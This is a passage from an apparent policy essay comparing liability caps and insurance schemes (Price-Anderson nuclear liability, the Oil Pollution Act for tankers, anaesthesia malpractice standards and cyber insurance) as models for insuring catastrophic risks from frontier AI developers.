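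An owner's current expected payment is still modest. The draft attached to Hanson's vote puts the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Three Mile Island used none of the retrospective premiums, but even if every core-damage accident used up the entire fund, an owner should expect to pay about $830,000 a year per reactor. Nearly all of this comes from the risk at other reactors, so making its own reactor perfectly safe would reduce the owner's expected payment by only about $9,000 a year.

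Shared liability therefore gives an owner very little reason to spend money on making its own plant safer, but some reason to want every plant inspected. It fits the argument about lobbying better than ordinary liability does, because each owner gains far more from a rule that binds everyone than from a precaution it takes alone.

But owners had bigger worries than these premiums. The NRC could shut a plant down, and another accident might have turned the public against nuclear power altogether. Trout cites research that credits the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, a constant threat of government action, and "shared liability in the form of fragile public trust". "Liability" is a metaphor here, since a utility loses public trust after a rival's accident whether or not anyone can sue it.

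Owners of large reactors can't be compared with one another the way states can be for workers' compensation, because the owners all had the same liability cap and the same regulator, and faced the same public alarm after 1979.

The dates also fit the argument poorly. Liability became a serious prospect between 1954 and 1957, and the act that capped it became law in September 1957. But the general view favored a limit from the beginning, so there was no change of position to attribute to liability. The government also wanted private companies to build reactors, which gave those companies bargaining power that most defendants lack. Shared exposure, which might explain cooperation on safety, began with the 1975 amendments. The industry organized INPO in 1979, and the NRC's rule on clean-up insurance followed, but Three Mile Island explains both of these steps better than the premiums do.

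A recent court case provides clearer evidence that lawsuits affect what the industry wants. Two sisters in Missouri sued over their exposure to radioactive material stored at a site there. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that they could rely on state standards of care even if the defendants had complied with federal radiation limits. Other appeals courts treat the federal rules as the only standard, which protects companies that comply from liability. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three such courts, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five.

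The Nuclear Energy Institute urged the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the court declined in May 2026. The industry plainly prefers a federal safety standard to a jury's judgment, as one would expect from the lobbying argument. But licensed companies give up little by supporting that standard, since they have to comply with it anyway.

In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed its most comprehensive update of plant licensing in decades. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, described the update as stripping out "rigid frameworks". If the new rules turn out to be weaker, INPO and the insurers will have to do more to prevent accidents, because the cap will still limit what owners owe.

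### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The value of any subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are, which nobody knows very precisely. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, according to an estimate in the draft attached to Hanson's vote. If an accident at one American reactor cost the public $200 billion, about $184 billion of that would be above the cap.

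If an accident as costly as Fukushima had a one-in-a-million chance of happening per reactor per year, the cap would remove about $184,000 of expected damages from each reactor annually. At one in 100,000, it would remove $1.8 million, more than the average premium for a single-reactor site. If every accident that damaged a reactor core cost as much as Fukushima, the draft's probability of core damage would put the figure at almost $10 million.

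These sums overstate what owners gain, because a utility that owed $200 billion would go bankrupt long before paying it all. Much of the loss above the cap would fall on victims or taxpayers with or without the cap. The American limit also applies to each incident separately, and Fukushima involved three reactors, so the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. According to media reports, the damage to the Japanese public exceeded $90 billion.

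A second objection is that the cap weakens the incentive to take care. With unlimited liability, a utility with one reactor and $10 billion in assets would lose all of its assets in an accident that did $50 billion of damage. Under the cap, it owes the public about $166 million.

Trout replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. He argues that a company's incentives improve if the law sets the cap well above what the company could pay and requires it to insure up to that level. The nuclear system supports his argument on compensation. Victims could collect $16.3 billion. Without the shared fund, they could collect at most $10.5 billion from the utility and its $500 million policy.

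But most of the $16.3 billion comes from other owners. The utility that caused the accident risks far less of its own money than it would under unlimited liability, so his reply holds for the incentive to take care only if insurers and other operators watch the utility closely. They do inspect it, and the utility also has a powerful reason to be careful because it could lose its reactor. An AI developer whose model helped a criminal cause a disaster might not suffer comparable damage to its own property.

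Supporters of the act also point out that it has cost taxpayers very little. From 1957 to 2018, American Nuclear Insurers paid about $522 million in claims and expenses, including those from Three Mile Island. That record is consistent with a safe industry, but also with one at risk of a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

### Copying the nuclear model for AI

Trout proposes a similar system for developers of frontier AI models. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the way the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). For these events, liability would have three features:

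- Strict: the developer would also lose most defenses based on the victims' conduct, though it could still argue that they had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their losses.
- Exclusive: only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to sue every company in the supply chain and insurers would not face claims for one event under many policies.
- Limited: a cap would keep insurance affordable. Trout suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would be unlikely to make developers more careful and would mainly lead them to do less.

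Developers would have to buy insurance for this liability, partly because they might be unable to pay all the damages they owed. Trout also expects the leading developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, since a company that sees less risk will push ahead faster. A premium turns a distant and uncertain loss into a yearly bill. Requiring every developer to buy cover also keeps insurers from being left with only the riskiest customers.

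Trout's most ambitious claim is that insurers would act as regulators. In most markets, an insurer hesitates to pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules because its competitors would benefit without contributing. It may also hesitate to criticize customers who could go elsewhere. Trout argues that these problems would disappear for catastrophic AI risks, because insurers would have to pool their money, as they did for reactors, and customers would have no other supplier. Because the pool would have no accident statistics to rely on, it would need to study how AI systems fail and monitor developers directly. He presents this as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement. He has since developed the insurance requirement into a fuller proposal while working for a company that underwrites AI risks.

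AI most resembles early nuclear power in the uncertainty that insurers would face. Nuclear engineers now have detailed risk models for individual plants, but insurers in 1957 had to cover a new technology. They were cautious and contributed only $60 million of the original $560 million. If AI followed the same course, the government would carry most of the risk in the early years, and insurers with little money at stake would have less reason to act as strict regulators.

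AI developers would also find it harder to share losses. With 95 reactors in the scheme, a $15 billion fund costs each owner $158 million per reactor. If five developers shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, and if one failed to pay, that $40 billion would be missing. A small group might find it easier to agree on standards and notice who was ignoring them. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so they could tell one another about safety problems without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep many of their methods secret.

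Developers may also be less willing to accept the bargain. Nuclear companies could refuse to build until Congress limited their liability, but AI companies have already built and sold their models without a cap, under tort law that may require victims to prove fault. Strict liability up to $200 billion could increase what they expect to pay, and a cap higher than a company's assets gives it little protection. If developers reasoned as utilities did about Price-Anderson, many would oppose Trout's version unless they expected a harsher alternative.

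The federal license is the hardest part to copy. A reactor owner must prove to the NRC that it has insurance, and the NRC can stop it from operating. The United States has no comparable license for frontier AI models, so a law requiring developers to carry insurance would need to give some agency the power to stop an uninsured company from training or releasing a model. Congress created the power to license reactors three years before it offered the nuclear industry a liability cap.

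## Oil tankers: strict liability for owners who cannot pay

A nuclear operator keeps its liability cap no matter how careless it has been. In 1990 Congress also capped the liability of oil tanker owners, but an owner loses the cap if it causes a spill by breaking federal safety rules. Congress passed the law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent around $2 billion on the clean-up alone, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, whereas a 1978 spill six and a half times as large had cost Amoco $85 million.

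Exxon could afford $2 billion, but many other tankers belonged to companies that were judgment-proof, meaning they owned little except the ship and could not pay large damages. The Oil Pollution Act, which became law on August 18, 1990, therefore required owners to prove in advance that they could pay up to the liability cap. It also phased in a requirement for double hulls and let states impose additional liability.

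### What an owner gains by obeying the rules

Federal statutes had imposed strict liability for oil spills since the early 1970s (Brooks, 2002, *Liability and Organizational Choice*), but capped it at low amounts. Before the act, a shipowner owed at most $150 per ton, up to $14 million (Price, 1991, *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*). The act raised the cap for larger tankers to the greater of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume).

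The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* removes the cap if the owner or operator, an employee or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. Failing to report a spill or refusing to help with the clean-up also removes it. The cap stays in place if the violation did not cause the spill, as with an unrelated lapse in paperwork.

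Under strict liability, owners are liable even if they were careful. Tying the liability cap to compliance gives careful owners some credit in court. They still pay, but only up to a known amount, which resembles a partial safe harbor.

If a tanker of 100,000 gross tons causes a spill that costs $2 billion, the 1990 law caps liability at $120 million. The cap's effect depends on who owns the ship. The one-ship companies in the table have $30 million in assets, and the payments shown there include money from insurers and guarantors.

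| Owner | Payment with the cap | Payment without the cap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil company able to pay in full | $120 million | $2 billion | $1.88 billion |
| One-ship company with $700 million of insurance | $120 million | $730 million | $610 million |
| One-ship company with only a $120 million guarantee | $120 million | $150 million | $30 million |

If such a spill had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, keeping the cap would be worth $1.88 million a year to the oil company and $30,000 a year to the company with only a guarantee. In the middle row, the insurer would bear most of the loss, so it has more reason than the owner to check that the ship obeys the rules.

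These figures leave out state law, which removes much of the reward for compliance. Brooks counts 23 coastal states with their own spill laws, 20 of which set no limit on corporate liability. In a state with no limit, an owner that had followed every federal rule could keep its federal cap and still owe the state most of the $2 billion. Congress could have made the cap more valuable by preempting state liability, but taxpayers or victims would then have borne any costs above the cap.

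Ordinary negligence does not remove the federal cap. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *National Shipping Co. Saudi Arabia v. Moran Trade Corp. of Del* (1997), an appeals court agreed that a tugboat owner had been negligent but still limited its share of the clean-up costs to $500,000.

Congress later used the cap to reward a specific precaution, the double hull. Since 2006 the basic limit has been $3,000 per gross ton for a single-hull tanker and $1,900 for a double-hull tanker, before adjustments for inflation. A double hull would lower the cap for the tanker in the example by $110 million.

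### The clubs that would not sign

Shipowners buy most of their liability insurance from protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers that the owners control. By 1994 the clubs were providing $500 million of pollution cover per tanker, and owners could buy another $200 million through them from the Lloyd's market. For most tankers this was several times what the act required. Owners and the Coast Guard still spent years arguing over proof of funds, because the clubs refused to guarantee payment.

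A club normally reimburses a member for claims the member has paid, and it can refuse if the member is insolvent or has broken the terms of the policy. A guarantor under the Oil Pollution Act has to pay claimants directly and cannot use those defenses. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* (1994), the clubs' chairman, Terence Coghlin, told Congress that guarantees could expose the clubs to unknown claimants, possibly without financial limit. Robert Kramek, the head of the Coast Guard, said the claim of unlimited exposure was false because the act limited a guarantor's liability to the amount guaranteed. He added that the clubs had provided oil pollution guarantees under American law since 1970.

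In July 1990, before the act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *Solons Reject Tanker Accord Boycott Grows* listed Shell, Elf Aquitaine, A.P. Moller and Petrofina among the companies already withdrawing tankers from American ports or planning to. Four years later, shipping interests warned that trade would stop if the clubs did not provide guarantees, an outcome that both sides called a "train wreck". Kramek said some in the industry believed that only a train wreck would make Congress amend the law.

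Tankers kept bringing oil to the United States despite the boycott. The National Academies' *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that American imports of oil by water rose by 19% between 1990 and 1994. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's seaborne oil trade, so even owners who disliked the law found it hard to give up that much business. An official of Intertanko, the independent tanker owners' association, admitted that more owners had kept coming than the association had expected.

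Tanker owners had until December 28, 1994, to prove they could pay. The Coast Guard had predicted that other guarantors would appear if the clubs did not provide guarantees, and two new companies, First Line and Shoreline, offered to do so. Under Shoreline's draft rates, the owner of a large tanker 11 to 15 years old carrying crude oil from the Persian Gulf to Louisiana would pay $201,000 per voyage, or about $1 million a year. Shortly before the deadline, some tankers were still sailing toward the United States without certificates, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply*.

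In 1996 the managers of three clubs helped create another guarantor, SIGCo. UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998) describes it as the market leader. The clubs still do not issue guarantees. According to West P&I's *Trading to the USA*, they write letters confirming a member's pollution cover, and the guarantors rely on those letters.

The clubs had therefore overstated what would happen if Congress held firm. But the new guarantors had an easier task than insuring an unlimited loss, because the act capped what each could owe and the shipowner's club usually stood behind the claim. Their arrival does not show that anyone would have guaranteed $2 billion for a single ship. The clubs' worry about open-ended exposure may also have had some basis. Insurance Insider's *Oil Pollution Act market retreats over stance of US Coast Guard* reports that several London insurers left this market after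 the Coast Guard sought compensation from policies covering more than one year.

### Escaping liability by shrinking

A shipowner can reduce what it stands to lose from a spill by putting each tanker in a separate company, even though this makes no voyage safer. If one company owns ten tankers worth $30 million each, victims of a spill from any of them can pursue $300 million of assets. If a separate company owns each tanker, they can ordinarily reach only $30 million. Price reported in 1991 that owners were dividing fleets this way, and that some oil companies were transferring title to their cargoes to foreign entities.

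Requiring proof of funds makes this tactic less effective, because every ship needs a guarantee based on its own tonnage, no matter how few assets its owner has. But dividing the fleet still protects the other nine tankers from claims above the guarantee, which arise after a catastrophe.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behavior across the economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, since the delay gives a company time to move dangerous work into a small firm before anyone sues. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and they found that between 1967 and 1980 small firms multiplied faster in hazardous industries than in industry overall. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had produced "roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations" in the United States.

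This large estimate may overstate the effect. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, observe that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. This matters because a subsidiary might keep the same managers and safety staff, which an independent contractor might lack. Something other than liability could also have favored small firms in those industries during the 1970s. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) compared states with different hazardous waste laws and found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

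Hansmann and Kraakman also disagree with Ringleb and Wiggins about the remedy. Ringleb and Wiggins took their result as a reason to doubt that liability can control such hazards, but Hansmann and Kraakman think it is a reason to make shareholders pay, in proportion to their holdings, for harm that the company cannot cover.

Brooks found that the largest oil companies did the opposite of what the theory of evasion predicts. In his numerical example, an oil company that ships its own oil takes care and earns an expected profit of 79. If it hires a small carrier, the two together earn 86, because the carrier spends less on safety and can pay for only half the damage from an accident. But a court might make the oil company pay the other half. If the chance of that exceeds 70%, shipping its own oil is more profitable. If the damage doubles, this threshold falls to 57%, because the carrier leaves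 more of the damage unpaid. Heavier liability can therefore discourage outsourcing, provided that courts sometimes hold the company that hired the carrier liable.

About 20 of the largest oil companies themselves carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped between American ports in 1989, 62.2% in 1990, and 66.7% in 1996. Chevron and ARCO explained that they wanted to control the ships that carried their oil.

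There is some reason to doubt the size of the jump in 1990. The act passed in August, so companies would have had to reorganize much of the trade before it became law or within a few months afterwards. Brooks checked the result by tracing the 20 largest operators of 1990 back to 1989, when they had moved only half as large a share. But companies chosen for their size in 1990 are likely to appear to have grown since 1989.

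His figures also exclude imports, where some large companies did cut back their own fleets. Shell decided to reduce its worldwide fleet from 90 tankers to 50 after a review prompted by the law, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell Slates Reduction in Tanker Fleet* (1991). Counsell, in *Heading for rougher water*, reported that oil companies were replacing their own ships with chartered ones to limit their liability, though that trend had begun well before 1990. Liability seems to have pushed some companies toward chartering and others toward using their own ships, depending on whether they expected to be held liable for a contractor's spill.

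### Fewer spills, with several possible causes

Tanker spills in American waters declined after 1990, but we cannot tell from the decline alone how much of it liability caused. Double hulls explain little of the improvement in the first few years, because the act phased them in by ship age and size, though they may have mattered more later. In 1991 an insurance broker told Price that underwriters were not yet convinced that double-hull tankers were less risky.

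Inspections changed sooner, as oil companies that still hired independent tankers set up elaborate and costly systems for checking them. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation, whose 1992 report Brooks quotes, studied ships calling at American ports from 1989 to 1991 and found early signs of a "flight to quality". This contradicted the common fear, expressed by industry and government officials to the Los Angeles Times (1991) in January 1991, that unlimited state liability was leaving some ports to small companies with leaky ships. The foundation's data covered only the first year or so under the act, but they came from actual ship movements.

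Companies inspected the ships they chartered partly because they feared paying for a spill, so liability deserves some of the credit for what inspections achieved. The effect of that fear is harder to separate from the effect of the general alarm that followed the Exxon Valdez spill. Tanker companies had seen Exxon's reputation suffer, which would have given them a reason to be careful even if Congress had done nothing.

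For other pollutants, researchers can compare states with and without strict liability. Austin and Alberini found that strict liability for hazardous waste reduced the number and severity of accidental releases, but only after allowing for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in states with strict liability. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule made no measurable difference. The findings on small firms fit the judgment-proof problem and suggest that tanker owners with few assets would have responded least to the new liability.

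### Compliance without much support

Tanker owners instead favored a 1984 international agreement that would have limited their liability and restricted the states' power to add to it. In July 1990, members of the House wanted the United States to join the agreement, but senators objected because it infringed on state liability laws, and the final bill left it out. Intertanko said it was disappointed, and it was still criticizing the act years later.

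Most owners complied anyway. A spokesman for an oil companies' marine association told the Oil & Gas Journal in 1994 that there had not been many complaints and that owners who wanted to trade in the United States had to follow the law. Exxon's shipping company began building a database that listed every federal and state regulation that applied to it and who was responsible for each one. A liability cap that depends on compliance gives a company good reason to keep track of the rules in this way. Exxon also complained that the new laws eroded its defenses and the principle of federal preemption.

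Greek, Norwegian and Swedish shipowners came closest to changing their minds. In 1994 they proposed that the United States require $2 billion of pollution insurance for every tanker importing oil, with a federally chartered facility providing the coverage that ordinary insurers would not. Stathes Kulukundis, who presented the plan, said that if an independent owner had owned the Exxon Valdez, the spill would have used up $700 million of insurance, the owner's assets and the $1 billion federal spill fund, and still left huge losses unpaid.

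Liability had led these owners to ask for compulsory insurance, as the argument about lobbying predicts. They were also asking for government help to get cover they could not buy. The Coast Guard rejected the plan as an answer to the dispute over guarantees but thought it deserved further study.

Liability is unlikely to have created support for the act, given the timing. Exposure became serious between the spill in March 1989 and the act's passage in August 1990, and the same act imposed both the liability and the safety rules. Congress passed it unanimously over the industry's objections, after the spill had outraged the public. Owners moved from boycotts in 1990 to general compliance by 1994, and the requirement to prove funds took effect for tankers in December 1994. The insurance proposal is the only case here in which liability plausibly led companies to seek a stricter rule.

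Even the companies that stood to gain from the rule requiring proof of funds did not support it. In 1994 Jerry Aspland, president of ARCO Marine, testified to Congress for the American Petroleum Institute, the large oil companies' association. He said the owners able to insure themselves or buy a bond, about a third of those affected, might gain a distinct advantage over competitors with less capital, but he asked Congress to press the Coast Guard for more flexible terms.

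## Anaesthesia and cybersecurity: when insurance leads to safety standards and when it does not

The tanker owners' insurers spent four years resisting a rule that Congress had written, but insurers can also help create safety rules where the government has none, as they did for anaesthesia in American hospitals in the 1980s. Malpractice payments had pushed up premiums for anaesthetists (anesthesiologists in American usage). The profession adopted detailed standards for monitoring unconscious patients, and insurers then gave discounts to doctors who followed them. American officials later hoped insurance would improve computer security in the same way. Companies bought a lot of cyber insurance, but no comparable standards followed.

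### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, argued in 2012 that insurers could do some of the work of government safety regulators. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they write that regulators have no general advantage in information and are not paid for performance. A review in Jotwell stresses their points that insurers build large databases to price risks and that competition gives insurers a motive to reduce risk.

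Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz took the opposite view in 2022. Insurance creates moral hazard, and they argue that deductibles, inspections and similar devices almost always do no more than limit the extra harm. Suppose an uninsured company causes $1 million of harm a year on average. Once insured, it would take less care and cause $1.3 million, but the insurer's inspections bring the figure down to $1.1 million, which is still $100,000 more than if the company had no insurance.

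Trout therefore credits insurers with a net regulatory effect only if harm falls below the level it would reach under liability without insurance. Both sides accept that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how often and what makes it possible.

### How malpractice premiums led to monitoring standards

A surge of malpractice suits in the mid-1970s drove some commercial insurers out of the market, while others raised premiums three- to fivefold. Sabella (1987), who ran a doctor-owned insurer in California, wrote in *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* that anaesthesia was among the specialties in the worst trouble. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) cites national figures from the 1970s in which anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of malpractice claims but 11% of the cost. By 1985 anaesthetists paid an average of $18,112 a year for insurance,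 according to Medical Economics.

Sabella's company, founded by doctors during the crisis, began setting conditions in 1975. Its policies required anaesthetists to use two methods of monitoring at once and forbade them to leave the room unless someone of similar competence took over. The political group behind the company also campaigned successfully that year for changes to California's malpractice law. These doctors wanted relief from lawsuits as well as fewer accidents.

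The most influential standards came from Harvard's nine teaching hospitals. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty there but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). The hospitals' insurer, CRICO, belonged to the Harvard medical community (Pandya, Majid and Desai, *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*). CRICO's director of loss prevention, James Holzer, asked the heads of anaesthesia to deal with the causes of the claims, and they set up a committee. One of its members, Jeffrey Cooper, recalls in PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* that insurers and doctors' organizations at the time usually fought claims in court and lobbied for limits on payouts.

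CRICO let Eichhorn, who chaired the committee, read its closed claims, the files on finished cases. The most important problem these cases had in common was that anaesthetists had not monitored their patients adequately. The committee wrote a minimum standard made up mostly of things most anaesthetists already did. It left out the pulse oximeter, a sensor that measures oxygen in the blood, because members expected some influential older colleagues to resist it. That decision almost split the committee. Harvard adopted the standards in 1985 and made them mandatory, and the expected resistance did not occur, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986).

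Pierce, who was president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, had meanwhile proposed a national committee on standards. Eichhorn brought the committee the Harvard draft, and the society adopted its own version in October 1986. Someone qualified in anaesthesia now had to stay in the room throughout an operation. Some practitioners had been leaving patients on a ventilator while they took a break. That person also had to check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and use an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected. The society encouraged pulse oximeters in 1986 and required them from 1989.

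Both committees deliberately called their rules "standards of care", a term from negligence law. Eichhorn thought an anaesthetist who willfully ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose in court. Unlike a safe harbor, which reduces liability for people who comply, these standards increased it for people who did not. The society's delegates still passed them easily. Most anaesthetists already roughly followed them, so the new legal risk fell mainly on a minority whose accidents probably raised everyone's premiums.

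That legal force has since discouraged the society from writing more such standards. Eichhorn thinks the society is very unlikely to write any new detailed standards of care, partly because of their legal implications.

### Lower premiums for doctors who complied

In 1987 Massachusetts approved an agreement between the state's anaesthetists and the Joint Underwriting Association (JUA), a state-controlled malpractice insurer. Anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards and used the new monitors received a discount of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy. The insurer later moved them into lower risk classes. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that the premium under the old rating had been $24,268 a year. By July 1990, a participant with the 20% discount paid about $13,800. Insurers in Texas, Kansas and Wisconsin offered discounts of up to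 25%.

Premiums were falling for other doctors too in some places, so anaesthetists' premiums relative to other doctors' are a better measure of the change.

| Insurer | Comparison group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Doctors' Company, California | Average doctor | 1.58 times (1976) | 0.83 times (1987) |
| St. Paul, national | Lowest-risk doctors | 5.0 times | 3.5 times (1989) |
| Massachusetts JUA | Lowest-risk doctors | 5.0 times (1987) | 3.0 times (1990) |
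| CRICO, Harvard | Lowest-risk doctors | 5.0 times (1985) | 3.0 times (1989) |

Premiums for anaesthetists at Harvard fell by 33% in 1989 alone, but Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, explains that this was partly due to a general cut for all specialties. The Californian improvement began long before the ASA acted, but after Sabella's company had imposed its own monitoring rules.

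Claims for injury from lack of oxygen (hypoxic injury) became much rarer in Massachusetts. Pierce counts 27 major claims at the JUA in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin's figures for the same insurer average only six to eight a year between 1975 and mid-1987, so the two probably used different definitions. The insurer received six claims in the second half of 1987, none of them against a doctor in the discount program, but the most careful doctors may have joined first. Patients often sue long after an operation, so it is hard to credit the program with the whole improvement in 1988.

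A Colorado insurer that published guidelines also reported fewer claims, even though it neither required anyone to follow them nor offered a discount. Discounts may therefore have mattered less than the advice. But anaesthetists did value discounts. Years later, the heads of anaesthesia at Harvard asked CRICO to reward doctors who took a one-day course in handling emergencies, and participants eventually paid 35% less than colleagues who didn't take it.

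### How far deaths fell, and why

According to Medical Economics, two in every 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic in the early 1980s died. AORN (2005) gives a later rate of one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anaesthetics. These figures imply a 40- to 60-fold fall. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, which summarizes studies from several countries, finds that recent rates are mostly below one per 10,000 and describes a two- or threefold improvement since the 1980s.

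The larger estimate probably compares death rates that were counted differently. In the APSF Newsletter's *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?*, a contributor defended a rate of one in 200,000 by citing the Harvard data. Those data covered 1976 to 1988, excluded sicker patients and counted only deaths due solely to anaesthesia. Most of that period came before the standards, so Harvard's death rate by this definition was already low.

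Reliable figures are still scarce. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* reports estimates of avoidable deaths in developed countries from one in 200,000 to about one in 10,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, checked the specialty's reputation for safety against mortality studies since 1966, and later writers cite his work as evidence that this reputation rests more on perception than on sound data.

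The evidence that the standards themselves prevented deaths is also thin. Eichhorn found 11 major accidents in about a million operations at Harvard, only one of them after the standards began. He judged that proper monitoring would have prevented the accidents responsible for 88% of the earlier payouts. But he had chaired the committee that wrote the standards. Islam and Auerbach also point out in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the drop was not statistically significant. About a quarter of the period fell after the change, so at the old rate the hospitals would have had about three accidents in that time, and the difference between three and one could easily be chance. Eichhorn cites a later review of more patients that found a more than fivefold reduction.

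Islam and Auerbach also describe a randomized trial of pulse oximeters in 20,802 patients. Doctors using the monitors noticed more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have fewer complications or deaths. This makes a large effect on common complications unlikely. The trial was too small to show much about rare disasters, because even at the death rate of the early 1980s, anaesthesia would have killed only about four of its patients.

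Pierce wrote in 1989 that people "hotly debated" the causes of the fall in claims. He gave much of the credit to standards and monitors, but also listed better training, better practitioners and better-organized departments. Other doctors credited safer drugs.

The evidence that liability led to the standards is stronger than the evidence that the standards saved lives. An insurer worried about payouts asked for action and supplied the files, and the Harvard committee said it hoped to slow the rise in malpractice costs. The liability threat became serious in the mid-1970s, the profession's leaders turned to standards in 1984 and 1985, and the national standards followed in October 1986. Other influences could also have contributed during the ten-year delay. A 1982 ABC television program warned viewers about deaths under anaesthesia, and the new monitors were just coming into wide use. The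 discounts began in 1987, too late to explain why the society acted, although the high premiums could.

Other specialties also faced the malpractice crisis, and several asked Massachusetts for lower premiums in return for safety programs, but only anaesthesia won approval. Eichhorn calls anaesthesia's standards the first of their kind in modern health care, so expensive lawsuits alone were evidently not enough to produce them. Most negligent injuries never lead to a lawsuit, and Silver (2004) argues in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in The U.S* that this leaves providers under too little financial pressure to improve. Anaesthetists may have felt more pressure than most, since families are likely to ask questions when a healthy patient does not wake up.

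### Why cyber insurers did not produce similar standards

In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal information. Customers learned of thefts they would otherwise never have heard about, and many sued. Insurers began to offer cover for the legal costs, which by 2015 averaged $1.07 million per breached company, according to figures in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

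The Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in October 2012 to discuss how to expand this market. Officials expected insurers to use claims to learn which precautions worked, and then to reward customers who took them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain why this largely failed. (Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique of insurers as regulators.) Insurers started with too little information about attacks. The law required companies to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies kept those quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early policies therefore covered little besides data breaches.

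Cyber insurers later collected claims of their own, but attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Attackers who find one route blocked will try another, whereas anaesthetists' mistakes are similar from one year to the next.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on questionnaires about measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection might have found the gap, but insurers that required intrusive inspections risked losing customers to competitors that didn't. Here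 competition worked against safety, contrary to what Ben-Shahar and Logue expected.

Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a retailer could spend $40,000 on security that would cut its expected insurance claims by $60,000. If its premium stays the same, the insurer gains $60,000 and the retailer loses $40,000. The insurer has given the retailer no reason to spend the money, though the retailer might still do so to avoid losses that its policy doesn't cover.

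Lawyers made the lack of information worse. After an attack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. These lawyers sometimes prefer that nobody record which safeguards were in place, because customers suing the company could obtain the report and use it as evidence. The insurer then pays the claim without learning how to prevent the next one. CRICO's files had given the Harvard committee that kind of information.

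A single attack can also harm many policyholders at once, because companies depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some of the worst events, such as attacks by foreign states. At various times they asked the government to share the largest losses.

### The controls insurers now require

Cyber insurers do have some influence on security. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many of them require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication. An article in Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication a standard practice. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff makes the milder claim that insurers' advice improved as they gained more data.

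These requirements probably led some companies to adopt precautions sooner. But attacks gave companies good reasons to adopt them anyway, so separating the two effects would require comparing insured and uninsured companies. Insurers also have trouble checking that customers keep the controls working. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security.

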